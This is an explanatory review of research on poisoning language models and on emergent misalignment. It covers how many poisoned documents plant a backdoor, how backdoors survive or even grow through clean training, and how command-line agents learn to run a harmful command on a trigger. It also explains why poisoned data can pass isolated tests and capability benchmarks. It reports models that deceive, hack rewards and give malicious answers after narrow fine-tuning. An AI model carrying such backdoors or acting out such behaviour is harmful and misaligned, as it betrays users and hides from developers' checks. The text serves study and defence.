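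Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, thought that testing three sizes from one model family was not enough to settle whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour when the poison consisted of answers to harmful requests (P = 0.001 after five passes through the data) or politically slanted news (P = 0.02). The third set was designed to plant a true backdoor, which would make the model write insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year. Larger models also tended to learn more of this behaviour, but the trend could have been chance (P = 0.13).

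The trend reversed in one family, Google's Gemma 2, whose larger versions were less affected. Leaving it out makes the trend significant for all three sets, but removing an exception after seeing the results is weak grounds for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues also mention that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, which could explain the trend instead. Because every set had 5,000 examples, 1% poisoned always meant 50 examples, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage.

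Together with the 72 models, this makes it plausible that a larger model makes the attack slightly easier and more clean data makes it slightly harder. Souly and colleagues draw the same inference, though their own comparison across sizes shows no clear advantage for the larger models with 500 documents, and with 250 only the smallest model differs noticeably.

### Where the percentage seemed to matter

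The best-known result suggesting that the percentage of poisoned data matters, rather than the number of poisoned examples, concerns preference data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a kind of post-training in which people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers the way those people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest annotator who marks the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

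Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, a little over 200, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes the answers and the attacker no longer chooses them, so training can reward a harmful answer only if the model happens to produce one.

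Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning 3% of the data and running the reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one. This exposed the model to more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5% would, but the backdoor was weaker, which they took as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. The evidence is thin because the second pass repeated the same prompts, and because they never changed the amount of clean data, so each higher percentage also meant a higher number. None of these studies kept the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones, which would settle the question for preference data.

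The case for percentages is stronger when the poison is meant to do general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text of which a share ε was corrupted and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C ε^a

with constants that drifted as the models grew and trained for longer. A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near its minimum the clean loss is flat, so it rises with the square of that distance. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues propose that this comes from data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. Whatever the exact exponent, more clean text makes ε smaller and the damage less.

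Clean text counteracts corrupted text here because both affect the same predictions, as the encyclopaedia and the forum did without the banner. It should also counteract a planted opinion or a false claim about a well-covered subject. When Graf and colleagues added comments favouring one company to the training text of a 65-million-parameter model, its preference for that company rose by 3.0 points at a share of 0.001%, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The number of comments rose with the share, so these figures do not isolate the share's effect. But the response was gradual, unlike the sudden change at 100 to 200 documents. The false vaccine articles planted by Alber and colleagues also had no trigger, so the researchers' assumption of a fixed share may be reasonable for that kind of poison, even though it fails for backdoors.

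### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. In a collection of 45 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about one token in 107 million, some 170 times more diluted than anything Souly and colleagues tested in pretraining. The 72 models also trained on at most twice the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, far below commercial practice. The cancellation of N gives some reason to expect the pattern to continue. But developers often use bigger batches for bigger models, and a bigger batch size B weakens the effect of each poisoned document. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

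The behaviours were also simple. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. But the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the random seed determined whether the backdoor formed. The clean examples taught the model not to take the hidden action when the trigger was absent. A model trained on too few of them took the action without the trigger, which exposed the backdoor.

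Planting a complex behaviour in pretraining may take far more than 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for agents trained from scratch. In these agents, 250 documents had no effect that survived post-training, and 2,500 worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts.

Even for simple triggers, needing only a few poisoned documents does not by itself make an attack easy. Souly and colleagues argue that growing datasets favour attackers, who get more places to plant text without needing to plant more of it. Anthropic replies that the attackers' difficulty is getting a developer to collect the pages they control, not producing enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make it longer. If the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, a longer page would help only to the extent that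 training splits it across different batches. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Anthropic tested this.

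## What clean training does to a planted behaviour

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it still works when people use the model. Before then, the model goes through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, almost entirely on clean data. In some experiments, this training removed the planted behaviour. In others, the behaviour survived almost intact, and in a series of experiments published in 2026, it appeared only after the researchers added clean data.

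### Slow decay under clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching backdoor into the Pythia model until it switched to German on nearly every triggered input, then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and its rate of decline varied with how they had mixed the poison into batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

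In a separate run, a late checkpoint received five poisoned batches and then finished the original training schedule, about 1,000 clean steps. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the rate falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so each further drop of that size takes ten times as much training.

The same clean text made the backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so a tester became less likely to stumble on the backdoor.

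A simplified picture of a network suggests why the decay is slow. A gradient step changes the connection between two units by

Δw = −η × a × δ

where a is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection and δ is the error signal at its end. Suppose the poison has built a unit that is active only when the trigger is present. On clean text a is zero, so the connection stays as it was. Real networks do not keep their features so neatly apart, and many training recipes also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, so some erosion is to be expected.

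Training data that contradicts the planted behaviour weakens it with fewer examples than unrelated clean data does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor also brought the rate near zero, but took about 100,000 of them. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviours differ. Developers can write contradicting examples only for behaviours they have thought of.

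### Early evidence on safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to carry backdoors that triggered behaviours such as writing code with security holes, then tried to remove them. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, the behaviours could resist supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that provoke it to misbehave. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

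Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider who posts text on the web could not do. So Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They called a behaviour persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from one trained without the poison.

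Three of the four planted behaviours met that standard. One backdoor made some finished models produce gibberish on every triggered prompt, and it persisted even at a dose of 0.001%. Another made models repeat their own prompts, which could expose confidential instructions. The third behaviour, which had no trigger, made models favour a chosen product or a false fact whenever the subject came up. Graf and colleagues later found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for a company, so whether this third kind of behaviour persists seems to depend on the details.

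The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests when the trigger was present, did not survive safety training, but the trigger still often made the models' answers break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full collection, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might keep this backdoor too.

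Clean preference training alone can disable a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that was planted by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples and had a success rate above 90%. After clean DPO, a reward model's scores had the same distribution for triggered and untriggered answers.

### A backdoor in command-line agents

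Hu and colleagues tested whether a planted behaviour could survive all the training that turns a base model into an agent. The behaviour was to run a harmful command when a request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then made the models into command-line agents, whose output a computer runs as commands. This later training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on terminal commands and general tasks, DPO on safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable answers.

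The team tested each finished agent on about 1,000 triggered requests, 32 times each. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in parentheses.

| Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

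The middle column is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many sessions, and the right-hand column gives the risk in any one session. Together, they show that the 1.7-billion-parameter agents' successes clustered on certain requests and in certain training runs. If tries were independent, a single-try rate of 10.9% would produce at least one success in 32 tries more than 97% of the time, but these agents reached only 51.9%.

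Models of all three sizes were trained on the same poisoned data, and the largest was by far the most vulnerable. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. A different trigger, a string that never appears in ordinary text, worked much less well, with the largest agents running the command at least once on 10.5% of requests.

Clean training also made the behaviour more frequent. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command at least once on an average of 30.2% of requests, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Clean fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, because it taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. DPO and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and 92.7%. These stages may have been too light to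 change it. DPO took only about 220 steps, at a fortieth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning, and its safety comparisons had little to do with terminal work.

### Stated rules and demonstrations

The figures in the table come from poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how such systems work. Hu and colleagues also tried poison that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations. This was much less effective, even though the demonstrations look more like the agent's eventual task. With demonstrations, the largest agents ran the command at least once on only 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for stated rules.

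Hu and colleagues propose that a demonstration teaches a model a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations in post-training can overwrite with better responses. They suggest that a statement teaches something more like knowledge. Post-training teaches the model how to use a terminal but doesn't contradict what it has learned about the rule, so the agent can still apply the rule. New triggers of the same kind worked as well as those in the poisoned data, so the backdoor was responding to the general pattern rather than to memorised examples.

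The experiment does not show that overwriting is the cause. Agents trained on demonstrations scored close to zero at every stage, so they may never have learned the behaviour in a form that could transfer to a new conversation format. The stated rules also appeared in 50 document styles and the demonstrations in 20, which may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' poison also imitated conversations, but most of the simpler behaviours it planted persisted.

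Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%. Among the finished agents, those with stated rules chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. The tests contain no triggers, and on trigger-free requests the agents ran the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries. The poison replaced one token in a thousand, too few to measurably reduce the models' skill.

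Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. They tested only a fixed command, and their training had no midtraining stage, so it is unknown whether their results would hold for a more flexible behaviour or more realistic training.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger cannot write training examples against it. The developer can instead plant a second, known backdoor and then train the model out of it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this 115 times on an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

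Planting the known backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the known backdoor's action. Training the model to drop the known backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived. When a model had several original backdoors, planting the known one erased only about 36% of them.

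Huang and colleagues could measure these effects because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A developer who didn't know the trigger could not directly check whether the treatment had worked. In one treated model they examined, the harmful action had stopped, but traces of the trigger remained in the network's internal activity. As with Zhang and colleagues' failed backdoor, a model can detect a trigger without acting on it.

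### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones created a backdoor. The title refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly grow stronger with dilution.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that does not mention the trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, the trigger. The replies contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other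 names or no name. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the user had the trigger name, and never for other users.

The extra training that came with the extra data was not the cause. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the full mixture still gave a rate of 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones gave at most 4%. Removing the names from the examples also brought the rate to 0%, even in set-ups where it had exceeded 90%.

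Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network that recognised handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After fine-tuning, the network classified 83.5% of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7, even though they had no patch. When the patch appeared on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the network answered 7 only 9.8% of the time. It had connected the label 7 with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4.

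Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch meant that only the patch, not the digits' shapes, could explain the poisoned labels. The network now classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, and at most 0.3% of unpatched ones. The backdoor was much stronger than without the added pictures, even though the network trained on each poisoned picture about 8 times instead of 38, because every run had the same number of training steps. When the team added 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the network classified 6.2% of the patched ones as 7s.

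### How a model divides the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Suppose that each poisoned example has two features: the task, such as a request to continue a list of numbers, with size 3, and the trigger, with size 1. The task is larger because it takes up most of the example, while the trigger is only a name. The model has a weight for each feature and must reproduce the full trait, 1, on every poisoned example:

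3 × w_task + 1 × w_trigger = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Training usually favours small changes to a model, and the regression represents this preference with a slight penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Of these pairs, the penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squares.

| Source of the trait | w_task | w_trigger | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
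| Task alone | 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Smallest fit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the smallest fit, the task accounts for 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for 0.1. An ordinary question from a user with the trigger name contains the trigger but not the task, so it produces only a tenth of the trait, perhaps too little to change the answer.

Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they add a second condition:

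3 × w_task = 0

The only pair of weights that satisfies both equations is 0 on the task and 1 on the trigger. The model now shows the whole trait in response to the same ordinary question.

The general formula for the share of the trait credited to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for exactly the same task. The constants a and c grow with the penalty and shrink with the square of the size of the task and the trigger respectively. With sizes of 3 and 1, c is nine times a. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, L approaches 0.1 without clean data and 1 with matching clean data, as in the worked example.

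When the penalty is not negligible, the formula also predicts that clean data cannot make up for too little poison. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, L can never exceed 0.25, however much clean data is added. In the number-list experiment, the backdoor likewise failed to form with 400 poisoned examples and began to appear at 500. Unrelated clean data should not help at all, and replacing the clean number lists with general instruction examples did give 0%.

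Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this account. A model trained only on poisoned lists had shifted slightly towards German on prompts with and without the trigger name, though not enough to affect its answers. After training on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large on prompts with the name and nearly absent on others.

Some results do not fit the formula. It gives almost no effect for poison alone, however many examples there are, but a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to learn the German backdoor from poison alone at about 50,000 examples. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also mattered. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never answered in German.

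The formula also doesn't account for how many poisoned examples land in each batch. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, Qwen's success rate fell when there was enough clean data to bring the average below one poisoned example per batch. Souly and colleagues spread their 250 documents far more thinly through pretraining. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so their result applies most directly to fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a sizeable share of the data.

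### Testing data in isolation

A company that buys or collects a fine-tuning dataset may test it by training a model on that dataset alone and looking for bad behaviour. The German number lists would pass this test, and they would also pass a reader or filter that checked them one at a time, because they contain only numbers. The backdoor forms when the company trains a model on the lists together with its own clean data, so it also needs to test a model trained on the finished mixture. That test will reveal the backdoor only if some of its prompts contain the trigger.

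The same problem can arise without an attacker. To keep a model from picking up a bad habit, some developers use inoculation prompts, which are instructions that explicitly ask for the habit during training. The model is meant to connect the habit with the instruction and drop it when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues paired such a prompt with examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing it well. They paired clean examples with an ordinary prompt, kept the total number of examples at 970, and tested for broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions.

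When the model was trained only on reward-hacking examples, 6.7% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were harmful, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the reward-hacking ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%. With a new prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention scoring or cheating, 9.5% of answers were harmful. A safety test of the reward-hacking data alone, or of the mixed model under its ordinary prompt, would have found little wrong.

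The clean data in this experiment did not have to match the poison closely. Replacing it with Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, still gave 9.7%. School mathematics problems gave 6.0%, which is no more than the poison alone. A dataset's effect can therefore change when a developer changes the ordinary data used with it.

Clarke and colleagues see another risk in training one model on the combined outputs of several specialist models, as some developers do. If one specialist has an unnoticed bad trait, its outputs act as the poisoned data, its subject acts as the trigger, and the other specialists' outputs act as the contrasting clean data. The combined model might then show the trait only in that subject. They suggest removing features that reveal each example's source, such as distinctive templates or tags, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Removing these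 features would not help when the trigger is the subject itself, because the developer needs to keep the subject.

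## How narrow training data changes behaviour in general

Some models trained on Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking examples, which were about cheating on tasks, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful or hostile. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

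### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. The users didn't ask for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

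Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second dataset contained the same insecure code, Betley and colleagues concluded that the code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. They proposed that a model generalises from the intention its training answers imply, and that adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them implies malice, while supplying a requested example does not.

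The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the original rates of misaligned answers at about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Narrow training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. The data can even be harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for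 out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, but a model trained on popular tastes did not.

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a similar effect in which the new behaviour was odd rather than hostile. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated bird names that a person in the 19th century would have written, and the model then answered questions about other subjects as if it were living in that period.

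Another experiment from the same work trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that when a prompt used that format, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers, and 11% of its answers to the standard open-ended questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally. The 90 answers created a backdoor even though a filter would find nothing suspicious in any single one.

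### What a misalignment rate measures

All these rates depend on how answers are scored. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The rates also depend on whether researchers include incoherent answers in the total. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen coder experiment, misaligned answers made up 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers.

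*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) collects further objections. Gupta and colleagues showed that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change the rate substantially. They also argued that the procedure doesn't separate a change in conduct from a general loss of ability, since a model that has become worse at medicine will also give dangerous medical advice. Dickson found that the rate is highly sensitive to the format of the model's answers.

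To address these problems, Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and measured ability separately. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The division puts behaviours with different starting rates on one scale. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because 60% is halfway between 20% and the worst possible rate, 100%.

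The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so part of its Δ may reflect lost ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and had a Δ of only 0.217, and six of the eight models lost less than two points. Models fine-tuned on matched good examples showed almost no change. The effect is therefore real in most of these models, although each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due only to the fine-tuning method having little effect on its unusual architecture.

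The older rate was a fair guide to the overall amount of damage, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to the kind of damage. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

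### A character from the pretraining data

The best-known explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes it imitate one of these characters more strongly. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each active only occasionally. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested what each one did.

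The team tested each feature by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model was writing. Ten features stood out. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

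Wang and colleagues suggest that the malicious character spreads because it lowers the training loss. A model that takes on this character gives a higher probability to every bad answer in the dataset, whatever the question. The character also has views on humanity and ways to make money, so these appear in the model's answers too.

Their reinforcement learning experiments support this. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned, although it had never been shown a bad answer to copy. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the broad behaviour must be easy to reach from what the model already contains. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

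Drake and Eberstadt extracted a misalignment direction (a particular pattern of internal activity) from one open-weight Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same size. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore helps cause misaligned answers, but about half of them remained without it.

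### Why the general solution comes easily

The persona account doesn't by itself explain why a model doesn't just learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that this narrower lesson is harder to learn. They did get models to learn it by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, so a narrow solution exists. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and more stable.

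The argument resembles Clarke and colleagues' regression, in which training attributed a trait to the larger feature because that required a smaller change. A model can fit every example in a purely medical dataset with a single change, which is to give bad answers in general. To give bad answers only about medicine, it would also have to keep medicine separate from other subjects, and the dataset has no examples that reward this.

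If the general solution is the default, ordinary changes to the training procedure should rarely avoid it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different patterns of raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found shrank towards zero as they added test questions. In most of their experiments with other models and datasets, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. These results fit the idea that the general solution is the default, though changing the learning-rate pattern is a mild intervention and the search covered only one model and one dataset.

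### Forgetting, capacity and prior tendencies

Broad misalignment seems to come from a model moving towards a misaligned persona, rather than merely losing its safety training and sliding back towards its base version. If the loss of safety training were the cause, misalignment should depend on how far a model had slid, whatever data caused the slide. Drake and Eberstadt measured both movements in the same set of fine-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models slid back about equally far whether they had trained on secure or insecure code. Only those that trained on insecure code with a method called LoRA moved towards the persona, and only those showed broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was not broadly misaligned until they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

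LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to each of the network's large matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, and r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. If a model adopts an existing persona because a solution specific to the training task would need too complicated a correction, then a higher rank should reduce misalignment. In Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, gave 0.3%.

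The pattern does not always hold. Smaller Qwen models had low rates of misalignment at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, and Wang and colleagues obtained misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the effect depends on both capacity and how close the training task already is to the persona. Bad advice written in prose is closer to it than code is.

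One of their results is hard to explain with a simple persona account. They trained a model on bad medical advice while pushing its activity away from the persona direction, which should have reduced misalignment. The misalignment rate instead rose from about 24% to about 50%, in all three training runs. They suggest that with openly harmful data, the persona direction is only one part of a solution spread across the network.

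What a model learned before fine-tuning also affects which questions it answers badly. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless the pretrained and fine-tuned models' answers were, and found correlations of about 0.3 across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores afterwards. Both figures are low enough that the fine-tuning data still matters. The persona and easy-general-solution explanations are compatible, since the general solution is plausibly easy to learn because the character already exists in the model. Domingues and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for the different explanations comes from different models, data and training methods, so it cannot settle which one is right.

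### Which bad examples do the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied data attribution to about 6,000 examples each of wrong advice on cars, careers and education. Let φ be a measure of misalignment and w the weight of one example in the training loss. The influence of that example is

dφ/dw = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example, ∇φ is the gradient of the misalignment measure, and H describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Leaving H aside, an example has a large influence when learning it moves the parameters in the same direction as becoming more misaligned. H is too large to compute exactly, so the team used an approximation.

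They checked the estimates by retraining. When fine-tuned on all the career advice, Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The differences were much larger between small selections, with one 5% of the bad examples producing a rate of up to 60% and a different 5% producing 20%.

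Even the least influential examples were therefore quite harmful. Part of the difference also comes from how well the model learned to give bad advice on the training subject. It did so just under 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth of the examples, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

It is not clear what makes an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong answers tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with the greater influence of plainly wrong answers. However, their grader excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

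The examples that matter most also differ between models. On the car advice, influence scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two subjects some correlations were negative. Scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A developer who wants to remove the worst examples would therefore do best to compute the scores on the model being trained, after a first round of training on the bad data.

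### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Real training sets contain far more good examples than bad ones, but a model trained on mostly good examples can still become misaligned. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once incorrect answers made up 25% of health advice or 75% of code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of answers were incorrect, although the tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

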